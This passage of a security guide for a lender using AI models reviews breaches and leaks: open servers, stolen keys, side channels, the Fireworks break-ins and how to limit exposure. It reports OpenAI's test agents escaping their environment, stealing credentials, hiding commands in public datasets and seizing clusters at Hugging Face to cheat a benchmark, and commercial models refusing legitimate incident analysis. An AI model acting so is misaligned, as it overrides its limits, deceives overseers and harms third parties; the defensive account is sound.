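In January 2025 Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys, and a visitor could have run commands on it. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say whether someone else had read it first. The lender's equivalent would be its log of applications.

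Open model servers are also common. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 internet-facing computers running Ollama, a program for using downloaded models on one's own machine. Nearly half of them advertised that their model could call other software. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, and its interface also lets a caller copy or delete models. The count shows how easy it is to leave a server open, but many of these computers are in people's homes, so it is a poor guide to how many businesses have made this mistake.

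In the easiest platform test for a lender to run, the assessor sends a harmless request without a credential to every address the lender controls, from a connection outside the lender's network, and records any response other than a refusal. The test should cover log viewers, notebooks, backup databases and trial servers. The lender should repeat it automatically every day, because a single settings change can open a server that was closed the day before.

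### How OpenAI's test agents entered Hugging Face

A break-in at Hugging Face combined several of these weaknesses. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent of unknown origin had entered part of the company's production systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing several models, with their usual refusals reduced, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software, got onto the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the exercises.

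Hugging Face then published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* on 27 July. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) says it ran to 23 pages when printed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the report's summary, which counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July and describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the test. OpenAI's later technical report provides most of the detail about what the agents took.

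The agents began with other people's credentials. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on the site, checked that they could be used to upload files, and shared them with other agents. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on the site. Ayrey's employer, Truffle Security, sells tools for finding exposed credentials and has an interest in a large number, but the 14 credentials show that public datasets do expose usable ones.

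On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face, whose workers automatically open datasets to show visitors the first rows. This dataset listed files on the worker's disk as part of its contents, so the preview returned those files, including the worker's credentials. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the platform filtered outside addresses but did not check local file paths. The agents also put code in a dataset's settings, which the worker ran while filling in a template. This let them give the worker commands, and they went on to run code on 41 workers.

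The agents controlled the workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face. A script on each worker checked the dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there. To a network monitor, much of this traffic would have looked like a Hugging Face machine connecting to the company's own site.

### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its containers in clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from the first foothold to full control of a machine. OpenAI says the agents had administrator or machine-level access in several clusters less than 13 hours after running code in a single worker.

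The decisive step relied on a stolen credential, not a new software flaw. The credential belonged to a service that several clusters shared, and noze reports that a configuration mistake had given it full administrator rights. The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so they could issue themselves valid credentials instead of stealing more. Another key let them into the company's private network, where they could reach 181 devices.

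Some defences did work. One agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked it from listing other parts of the cluster or reading the stored secrets. Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but software can easily make thousands of attempts, and only a few need to succeed.

The two companies' accounts, taken together, give this picture of the damage:

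| Part of Hugging Face | What the investigations found |
|---|---|
| Test datasets | Agents reached five customer datasets that appear to concern ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark |
| Private files | Agents copied a 16-megabyte archive and a 731-megabyte file, both from CyberGym |
| Code repositories | Agents downloaded four private repositories and altered a private repository, but the change never reached released software |
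| Dataset service's internal database | Agents read it but did not write to it |
| Customer records | Agents read operational data about search queries |
| Customers' other models, datasets and applications | Hugging Face found no effect |
| Published software | Hugging Face's checks found it clean |

The accounts differ on whether the code was changed. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized changes or branches (separate working copies of a code repository). OpenAI says that an agent altered a private repository, proposed the change and triggered an automated test, after which the branch was deleted. The statements could both be true if Hugging Face counted only changes and branches that still existed. A customer who read only the first statement would not have learned that the agents could write to the company's code.

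noze's summary also reports that network logs rule out bulk extraction from the internal database, a finding that needs the same care. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that some data could still have left without bulk extraction. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-intelligence team found two public repositories that the agents had used for storage and recovered 510 of 544 objects, including files taken from Hugging Face with their contents largely intact. This is useful outside evidence because the main accounts come from the company that was attacked and the company whose models attacked it. Since the repositories were public, a third party could also have picked up the same files.

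The incident shows how far an intruder can get, but the untouched customer models are weak evidence that Hugging Face's defences would protect a lender's model from someone who wanted it. The agents wanted test answers, not loan models, and they were fairly careful. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that every destructive cloud command had been a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A thief with the same access might have looked for private models first.

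### Why the alarms came late

In its first account, Hugging Face credited its AI-assisted alert system with connecting the signals and finding the intrusion. In its later report, as summarised by noze, it admitted that several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody treated them as urgent enough or connected them in time. The agents did most of their work over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

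OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged its agents for scanning the research network, and the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over the software-supply service. It repaired the service and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI's statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" is true of activity on its own network, but it is easy to misread as a claim that OpenAI found the break-in first.

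The clean-up also took more than a search of the logs, because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. noze reports that a plain search found only a quarter of the stolen credentials. Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models to read the attack logs, but the models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the company switched to an open model on its own machines. A lender in the same position should replace every credential that a hijacked machine could have read, even if it does not appear in the logs.

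### Answers delivered to the wrong customer

Data can also reach strangers without an attack. On 23 September 2025 Google found that its Vertex AI service was sending some answers to the wrong recipients. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) attribute the fault to internal relay servers that mishandled a certain kind of web request, so that the answer to one request could arrive as the answer to the next. The fault affected Claude models, many open models and some models that customers had deployed themselves, when they sent answers piece by piece. It did not affect Google's own Gemini models.

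Google had fixed everything by 28 September and published its bulletin on 21 October, so a customer who relied on the bulletin learned of the fault four weeks after Google did. The bulletin describes the number of misdirected answers only as "a limited amount".

For a lender, such a fault threatens integrity as well as confidentiality. Another company could receive the €2,400 net pay read from the applicant's payslips, and the lender could receive someone else's figure and use it in her score. The lender can guard against using the wrong figure with little effort by putting a random reference number in each request, telling the model to repeat it, and rejecting any answer with the wrong number. This check does not stop the applicant's data from reaching another company. A dedicated connection to the model would protect her better, since Google's dedicated and private connections did not have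 the fault.

### What timing and traffic reveal

Side channels also let an attacker learn about conversations without breaking in. Many chat services send an answer a few words at a time over an encrypted connection. The encryption hides the words but not the sizes and timing of the packets. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained software to recognise conversations about money laundering from these patterns and tested it on 28 language models. Even with an assumed 10,000 other conversations for every one on the target subject, the software found 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations for many models, with no false alarms. Someone who controls a Wi-Fi network could use this method to learn the subject of a conversation, but not its text.

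That threatens a customer who asks a chatbot about a debt more than it threatens the payslip reader, because everybody already knows that the lender's requests concern payslips. The lender's software can also wait for the complete answer, which removes most of the pattern.

Caches create another side channel. A provider may keep its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guessed text and infer from a quick response that someone else sent it recently. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues detected sharing between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The attacker has to guess the text from its beginning, so the lender should put its standard instructions before the applicant's details. It should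 also ask the provider to keep its cache separate.

Neither attack recovers any weights. Response times can give a rough idea of a model's design, as the NightVision tests showed, but a thief who wants the weights needs access to the files.

### How long a theft takes

A thief who has reached the files still has to get them out, and that takes time:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 / speed in bits per second

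A model with one trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. The lender's scoring model consists of only four numbers, but the file containing them and the code that computes the features might take up 4 megabytes.

| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with one trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each | 16 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 36 hours |
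| Larger file taken from Hugging Face | 731 megabytes | 6 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| Smaller file taken from Hugging Face | 16 megabytes | 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Lender's scoring model | 4 megabytes | 0.03 seconds | 32 seconds |

A laboratory that limits its model servers to the slower speed, 1 megabit per second, has three months to notice the theft of its largest model, while the lender has half a minute under the same limit. At that speed, intruders who stayed for three days, about as long as the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems, could send out 32 gigabytes. That is 3 percent of the trillion-weight model but two full copies of the fine-tuned one.

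Developers also often store the changes from fine-tuning in a small add-on file, called an adapter, and leave the original model unchanged. If the lender fine-tuned an open model this way, a thief could download the original legally and would need to steal only the adapter. Transferring a 50-megabyte adapter would take under seven minutes at the slower speed. A stolen credential is much smaller and would transfer almost instantly even at that speed.

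Many model servers can work under a speed limit because text takes up so little data. At 1 megabit per second, a server could send about 60 answers of 2,000 characters every second, far more than the lender needs. But the limit has to apply to the combined traffic of all the machines that can read the file. A thief who splits the trillion-weight model among 100 machines, each with its own 1-megabit limit, needs only 22 hours to send it out. He could also store each weight less precisely before sending it, which might halve the file's size with some loss of quality.

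In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents obtained the 731-megabyte file by presenting a forged credential to the platform from a machine elsewhere. A limit on what the hijacked workers could send out would not have applied to that download. A platform that lets customers download their own models also needs to monitor how much each account downloads and from where.

Limits on destinations can fail in a similar way. The agents sent much of their traffic through well-known public services, which security filters tend to allow. In 2024 Google fixed a gap in its own network barriers that let Vertex AI fetch an image or video from any address given in a request to Gemini. An intruder inside the barrier could put stolen data in the address, and Vertex AI would send it out when it requested the file. A list of permitted destinations should name the exact services and accounts that a server needs,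 and the assessor should check whether any permitted service will contact other addresses on the server's behalf.

### Protecting a small model

Since the lender can't rely on slow connections, it has to keep intruders from reading the scoring model at all. The best place to start is uploaded files. A platform can open each one in a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, that has no credentials or network connection and is deleted afterwards. Only the finished preview or payslip text leaves the machine. This makes processing slower, and some legitimate datasets need to fetch other files, which they can't do without a network connection. Had Hugging Face's workers been built this way, there would have been no credentials for the first malicious dataset to reveal.

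Stronger separation between tenants costs more. Giving each tenant a virtual machine separates them better than containers do, and giving each a physical machine is better still, though it leaves expensive processors idle. The lender's scoring model needs no graphics processor and can run cheaply on a small server, so there is little reason for it to share a machine with other tenants. For the fine-tuned language model, the lender should ask the provider what separates tenants and how quickly it installs fixes for the software that connects containers to graphics processors. With the provider's agreement, the lender can also open two accounts, plant a marked file in one and try to reach it from the other, though failing to reach it doesn't prove that the separation is secure.

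Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, but an intruder who still controls the machine can request another when it expires. Even a one-hour credential allows 720 commands at a rate of one every five seconds. Limiting what each credential can access matters more. The worker that calculates the lender's scores should be able to read only the scoring model, and the program that opens payslips should not be able to read the model at all. Keys that create other credentials need the most protection, preferably in separate hardware that signs tokens on request but never releases the key.

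The platform can also use confidential computing to keep the model encrypted while it is in use. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so that neither the platform's staff nor an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can read the model's weights from it. The processor also signs a statement of which software it is running, a step called attestation, and the lender's system releases the key to the scoring model only after checking that statement. Memory encryption would not help if the flaw were in the lender's own program, because code inside the protected area can read everything there.

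In 2025 researchers published physical attacks on this protection. *Battering RAM*, from a team led by researchers at KU Leuven, broke the protection of Intel and AMD processors with an older type of memory. It used a device costing about $50 that sits between the processor and its memory and redirects data. *TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, used equipment costing less than $1,000 for a similar attack on machines with the newer DDR5 memory. It extracted the secret keys behind attestation, which an attacker can use to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers also showed that this undermines the attestation of Nvidia's protected graphics processors.

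All of these attacks require someone to fit a device inside a server, and Intel and AMD say their protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. Confidential computing therefore remains useful against remote intruders like the agents at Hugging Face, but it is much weaker against a technician in the data centre or a small provider that the lender has no reason to trust. A lender that pays for it should find out where the servers are and who can open them, because it cannot tell a forged attestation from a real one remotely.

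## Tracing who else holds keys and copies

Even on a secure platform, anyone with a valid credential can open the lender's files. The lender's staff, its suppliers and the companies those suppliers rely on all have such credentials, and many of them also keep copies of what they open. An assessor therefore has to trace each item on the lender's list through these people and companies to find out who could expose it.

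The closest public match to the lender's situation is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. The intruders reached several customers' data, including Uber's, and used one customer's data to get into that customer's systems.

### Following a payslip and a key

The assessor starts with one item and writes down every place that holds a copy. For each place, the assessor records who can open it, which credential they use and where they keep that credential. The assessor then adds the credential to the list as a new item and traces it the same way. If a supplier won't say who has access, the entry stays on the list with access marked as unknown.

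A loan applicant's payslip is stored in the lender's upload folder, and a nightly backup copies the whole folder. The lender's software sends the payslip's text to the laboratory that runs the language model, which may keep requests for some time. Another firm might have the payslip in a sample it uses to test the prompt, and an engineer might have attached it to a support ticket to show an error. Routine work could therefore leave five copies.

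The key to the language model spreads in much the same way. The lender's software needs it, so the service that hosts the software stores a copy. The testing firm has the same key or one of its own, and an old version of the code may contain another copy.

| Item | Who else may hold it | Copy that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips and their text | Laboratory, testing firm, backup service | Attachment to a support ticket |
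| Scoring model | Platform, consultant who built it | File sent to an auditor |
| Fine-tuned language model | Platform, engineers who trained it | Half-trained versions saved along the way |
| Past loan records | Platform, testing firm | Sample on a development machine |
| Cut-offs and approval rule | Software supplier, loan officers | Slides for training new staff |
| Application log | Log-analysis service | Export in a spreadsheet |
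| Key to the language model | Hosting service, testing firm | Old version of the code |

The number of holders matters as well as how careful each one is. If n holders each have a chance p of leaking an item in a given year, independently of one another, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder of keys or copies had a 2 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 15 percent with eight holders and 10 percent with five. The 2 percent is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. The calculation also assumes that holders are independent, which isn't true of suppliers that use the same cloud provider. Still, the lender can often remove a holder for less than it would cost to check one properly.

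Some companies that hold keys or copies of data play no part in producing decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* describes a 2025 theft from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The stolen data included names, email addresses and rough locations. Braintrust, which helps customers evaluate their AI models, stored customers' keys to AI providers. In May 2026, it asked customers to replace those keys after hackers got into one of its cloud accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.

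Asking suppliers what they keep will not reveal every copy. A researcher publishing as cereblab tested Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, on 12 gigabytes of files that the model never read. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) reports that the tool sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and 5.1 gigabytes to xAI's storage. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads, because it controlled only whether xAI could train on the data. The uploads stopped on 13 July after xAI changed a setting on its servers.

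The researcher planted a marked file and recovered it from the intercepted upload. The lender can run the same test with an invented payslip on a machine it controls. If a tool sends far more data than the model needs, the lender has probably found another copy to add to the list.

### The two break-ins at Fireworks

Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks, founded in 2022, has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October, the company discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to enter customers' accounts. The intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Environment variables are settings a program loads when it starts, and they often include passwords and keys.

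The second break-in began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines, ran their own program and obtained more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

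A Fireworks customer that had asked only about the service that answers its requests would have missed the development machines and the company that hosted them. The lender should ask each supplier where it tests, whether it uses real customer data there, and who owns the machines.

In its first public notice, Fireworks reported no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or data, but it revised this statement on 9 November. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes both versions.

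| Type of data | First notice | Revised notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stored secrets, such as keys | Accessed in a limited number of accounts | Accessed in a limited number of accounts |
| Account and billing information | Not known to be affected | Accessed |
| Customers' datasets | No evidence of access | Accessed for a limited set of accounts |
| Customers' models | No evidence of access | "Incomplete models" accessed for a limited set of accounts |

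The billing data included addresses, invoices and payment histories, but Inc. Russia reports that it did not include card numbers.

For a lender, the phrase "incomplete models" is the most important part of the notice and the hardest to interpret. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* words it as "incomplete model weights". The thieves may have got only some of a model's files, and a large language model with missing layers is close to useless. They may instead have got versions saved partway through training, which would run but perform less well. Or they may have taken only adapters, which they could use if the original models are open. An affected customer should ask Fireworks for the names and sizes of the files.

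### Uber's driving licences and its silent alerts

Uber told Iowa's attorney general that the thieves had used a supplier's credentials to enter a cloud storage area, and later confirmed that the supplier was Fireworks. The thieves took images of driving licences and text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The extracted text suggests that Uber was using a model to read documents, much as the lender does with payslips, though the filing describes the job only as the service provider's work.

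In *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup*, Gil gave an early count of 7,870 people, based on notices covering three states. Uber later reported a total of 149,346, about nineteen times as many, in a filing with Oregon's attorney general, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*, which cites TechCrunch. Uber told drivers in California that it had not identified any misuse of the data so far.

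According to the Iowa filing quoted by ITPro, Uber's cloud security team oversaw the storage area that Uber had set up specifically for the supplier's work. The team had turned on alerts, but none went off because the thieves used valid credentials and data flows made possible by the break-in at the supplier. The lender's files therefore aren't safe in its own storage if a supplier can read them. Limiting the supplier to one storage area helped, since the stolen credentials gave no access to Uber's other systems.

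The dates in the Uber case matter for anyone writing a supplier contract:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks identifies malicious activity |
| 7 October | Thieves take Uber's data, according to Uber |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber and publishes its first notice |
| 13 October | Uber determines that the thieves accessed drivers' data |
| 9 November | Fireworks revises its notice |
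| 10 November | Uber dates its letter to Californian drivers |

If these dates are right, the thieves took Uber's data the day after Fireworks first noticed them, and Uber knew about the stolen personal data for almost four weeks before Fireworks revised its public notice. On 7 November, Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still reported that Fireworks had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. Fireworks may have considered storage overseen by Uber to be outside its own platform, but a customer who relied on the October notice would have concluded that its data was safe.

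### Notion's chats and Cursor's old records

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to classify customers' conversations with its AI assistant. This supported Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Fireworks told Notion of the breach on 2 November. At first the developers believed it affected only synthetic test data. The next day, Notion cut the connection and deleted its files at Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the thieves might have real customer data, and two days later Notion confirmed that the thieves had chat transcripts.

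Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the transcripts came from fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces and that most could not be linked to a particular user. They had no author names or workspace numbers, but they contained everything people had typed, which could include passwords. The lender's payslips would be easier to link to a person, because a payslip normally names the employee. A lender in Notion's position should also save a list of its files before deleting them, so that it can still work out whose data the thieves might have.

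Cursor's case shows how far an attacker can get starting from a read-only key. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area the two companies used to share data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarises what followed.

| What the attacker had | What it gave access to |
|---|---|
| Cursor's storage key, exposed by Fireworks | Records of users' coding sessions, mostly from 2025 |
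| Credentials in some of those records | Cursor's online tools, with archived code, support data and more credentials |
| A stolen internal credential | The store of files behind Cursor's extension marketplace |

On 29 October the attacker put a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. The tampered copy tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to users' computers. According to CNA, Cursor believes a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Cursor found no effect on its own application or on customers' code repositories.

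According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attack began with session records from less than 0.05 percent of users, and the exposed credentials affected less than 0.01 percent of customers. An assessor could easily have dismissed such small shares. The key was read-only, so the attacker could not change the records but could still read the credentials in them.

The lender's application log could also expose credentials. If a broker once typed a password into a comment field, or an engineer logged a whole request with its key, anyone who can read the log can use that password or key. Software that searches text for credentials can find most of them. The lender should run it on old logs and on anything it is about to share with a supplier.

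### A market for other people's AI accounts

Fireworks says the evidence links the first break-in to a financially motivated criminal group that sells access to AI models. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, which means using a model with a stolen credential, or selling that use to others, while the victim gets the bill. No group has publicly claimed the theft.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), based on research by Google, reports that some groups break in and others resell the access. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns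 AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, the average advertised price per stolen account more than doubled during 2026.

The attack on Fireworks was part of a wave that the security company Wiz calls Black October. By mid-November Wiz had counted 15 affected platforms but had not found a common flaw or enough evidence to blame a single group. Several of the platforms stored customers' keys in environment variables, as Fireworks did.

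Infobae reports that Wiz traced two stolen keys in detail. Within 30 minutes of each theft, somebody sent a single request to check that the key worked. The first key then received 14 to 120 calls a day until the fourth day, when someone made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The second key was quiet for a week and then received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. The calls probably cost more than $100,000 in total. Each victim could have prevented nearly all of the cost by replacing the key in the first few days.

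OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, lost keys on 16 October when attackers got into the part of its service that manages users' credentials for AI providers. Users reported charges of hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack. The company has not disclosed how the attackers got in, and no one can tell from the charges alone whether the keys were used for distillation or ordinary resale.

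The clearest evidence of what the thieves wanted comes from Railway, which hosts other firms' software. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that the intruder searched Railway's database for variables whose names matched those of AI providers' keys. No source shows that the attackers in any of these cases were looking for scoring rules, cut-offs or other decision logic. Any company with a language-model key on one of these platforms, including a lender, would have been a target for that key.

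However, the damage can extend beyond what the thieves were after. Uber's drivers had their data stolen even if the thieves mainly wanted keys. Anyone who bought a key to the lender's scoring model would also get the exact scores that make the model easy to copy. Reseller customers want powerful general models, so they would probably ignore such a key, but a fraud ring could recognise its value.

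### Employees and partners with permission

Insiders can steal material using their own credentials. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he copied material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The material filled thousands of pages and covered the chips and software Google uses to train models, not the models' weights.

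Ding's method avoided copying the original files. A monitoring system that looks for known files leaving the network may miss text pasted elsewhere. It also couldn't protect the lender's scoring model, because an employee with legitimate access could memorise the model's four numbers. The lender can, however, limit how many people see them.

Partners have leaked whole models. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on a public message board. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. A watermark can't undo a leak, but it can help identify whose copy was leaked.

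Mistral's code also leaked in May 2026. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company denied in September that hackers had broken in again, and that code then on sale closely resembled the earlier leak. Thieves can sell the same files many times, so the new offer is weak evidence of a new theft. A customer can check such a denial by asking whether the seller's sample includes anything written after the first leak.

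As of November 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed that outsiders stole the weights of its closed flagship model. LLaMA leaked after Meta had given it to outside researchers, and the leaked Mistral model was an old one that a customer held. The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that flagship weights are safe, since a laboratory might not notice a theft or might not disclose it. It is also little evidence that lenders' models are safe, because they have fewer protections. Fireworks' customers lost at least parts of their models.

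One carelessly exposed key can give outsiders access to many private models. In 2025 an xAI employee left an API key in public code, and the key could query at least 60 private models, some apparently fine-tuned on data from SpaceX and Tesla. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed credentials, warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

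Wiz looked for similar leaks at 50 AI companies in 2025 and found them at 65 percent. One credential, in a deleted copy of a company's code, gave access to about a thousand private models. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* adds that about half of Wiz's warnings got no response or never arrived. The lender should publish an address for such warnings and make sure more than one person reads them.

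### Narrow keys and short storage

A narrow key gives access only to what one job needs. The firm that tests the lender's prompt should have its own key, which works only for the payslip model, from that firm's network addresses and until the contract ends. If the firm loses the key, the lender can cancel it without stopping live applications, and the bill will show which key the thief used. Separate keys take more work to manage, but the lender has only a few suppliers.

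A spending cap limits the loss further. If the lender normally spends €4 a day on reading 400 payslips (invented figures), it could set the cap at €20, which leaves room for a busy day. The buyer of a stolen key would be cut off once the day's spending reached €20. The lender's own applications would also stop if they shared that key, so a thief could shut down the payslip reader for the day. Separate keys with separate caps avoid most of this problem. The lender also has to set the cap at the provider, because a thief could bypass a limit in the lender's own software.

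Access for the supplier's own staff also needs to be narrow. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information* reports that after the October break-ins, Fireworks removed unnecessary elevated privileges and made it harder to create unauthorised credentials. The lender can ask a supplier how many employees can open a customer's files, whether a second person must approve that access, and whether the customer can see a record of each time it is used.

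Deleting old data reduces what a thief can reach with any stolen credential. If the lender shares 400 payslips a day with a supplier and deletes each one after a week, a thief finds at most 2,800. If it keeps them for four years, the thief finds 584,000. The lender may need to keep payslips longer in case it has to explain a decision, but it can store those where the supplier can't open them. Cursor's stolen records were mostly from 2025, so deleting records after six months would have removed most of them before the break-in.

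Fireworks has warned customers that removing a key from its platform does not make the key invalid. Any copy still works until the key is revoked with the provider that issued it, so the lender has to revoke it there, create a new one and check the provider's records for calls the lender did not make.

### When the lender holds the encryption key

The lender can also encrypt the files it stores with a supplier and keep the decryption key itself. The supplier must then ask the lender's key service each time it needs to open a file. This protects backups and discarded disks, and it keeps out employees who can copy files but lack permission to decrypt them. The lender can also make every stored copy unreadable by switching off the key, which would be useful if a supplier shut down. Zeabur, one of the platforms in the October wave, said after its breach that it would shut down.

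This protection fails when the intruder can act as a program that is allowed to decrypt. Railway had encrypted its customers' environment variables. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, the intruder used an unknown flaw to read a credential from a machine that prepared customers' software. He used the credential to reach a copy of Railway's own code, found a faulty identity check in it, and obtained access to the encrypted database and the means to decrypt it. He could have decrypted the variables of up to 100,000 workspaces.

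Railway held the decryption key, but moving it to customers would not have solved the whole problem. A hosting service has to give a program its settings in readable form whenever the program starts, so it must be able to request decryption. An intruder who controls the machine that sends those requests can get the settings decrypted too. Uber's storage probably had the same weakness, since the thieves came in through access that the supplier was supposed to have.

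The lender's key service should therefore limit how many files it decrypts and for which job. A supplier that reads 400 new payslips a day has no reason to decrypt last year's. The service can also log every request and keep the log outside the supplier's systems, so that an intruder in those systems cannot delete it. These measures don't protect files that someone has already decrypted and copied. The lender also has to keep a spare copy of the key somewhere safe, because without the key it could not read the data itself.

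### Alerts and notice from suppliers

Uber's alerts did not go off for a valid credential. To catch a thief who uses the supplier's access, an alert has to compare what the supplier does with what its job requires. The lender could set an alert to go off when the supplier reads more than 1,000 payslips in a day, opens a payslip that is over a week old, or connects from a new network. It can also put a few fake payslips in the folder. No job ever uses them, so any attempt to open one is suspicious.

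A hard limit is better than an alert if nobody is watching at night. At 1,000 files a day, a thief would need about five months to copy one file for each of the 149,346 people in Uber's filing. The limit will sometimes stop legitimate work, such as when applications pile up over a holiday, so someone at the lender must be able to raise it for a day.

The 800,000 model calls made with the first stolen key that Wiz traced came at about 27,000 an hour, so a limit of 1,000 an hour would have stopped them in just over two minutes. The earlier calls, at 14 to 120 a day, were too few for any sensible volume limit to catch, but an alert for requests from an unfamiliar address would have had a better chance.

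Contracts should cover what the lender cannot see for itself. Under European data-protection law, a supplier that handles personal data for the lender must tell the lender about a breach without undue delay. The lender then generally has 72 hours to notify the authority. A contract can set a specific deadline for the supplier, such as 24 hours after it suspects that someone has entered a system holding the lender's data. Fireworks told customers between one and three days after it found the first break-in. That was soon enough for customers to replace a key before the kind of heavy use that Wiz observed, but too late to prevent the theft of Uber's data.

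Early notices will often be wrong, because a supplier that must report within a day has little time to investigate and some alarms will turn out to be false. The contract should therefore require the supplier to state which systems it has and has not examined, and to correct the notice as soon as it learns more. A customer reading "no evidence of access" could then tell whether Fireworks had checked the datasets and found nothing or had not yet looked.

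The same terms should apply to the supplier's own suppliers, since the second Fireworks break-in began at one of them. The contract should name these companies and require the supplier to give notice when the list changes and to keep its access records long enough for an investigation, perhaps a year. A small lender may not be able to get all of this from a large platform, but it can still decide what to send, and it doesn't need anyone's agreement to remove names and account numbers from payslips before sending them.

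## Checking whether outsiders can read or change the decision steps

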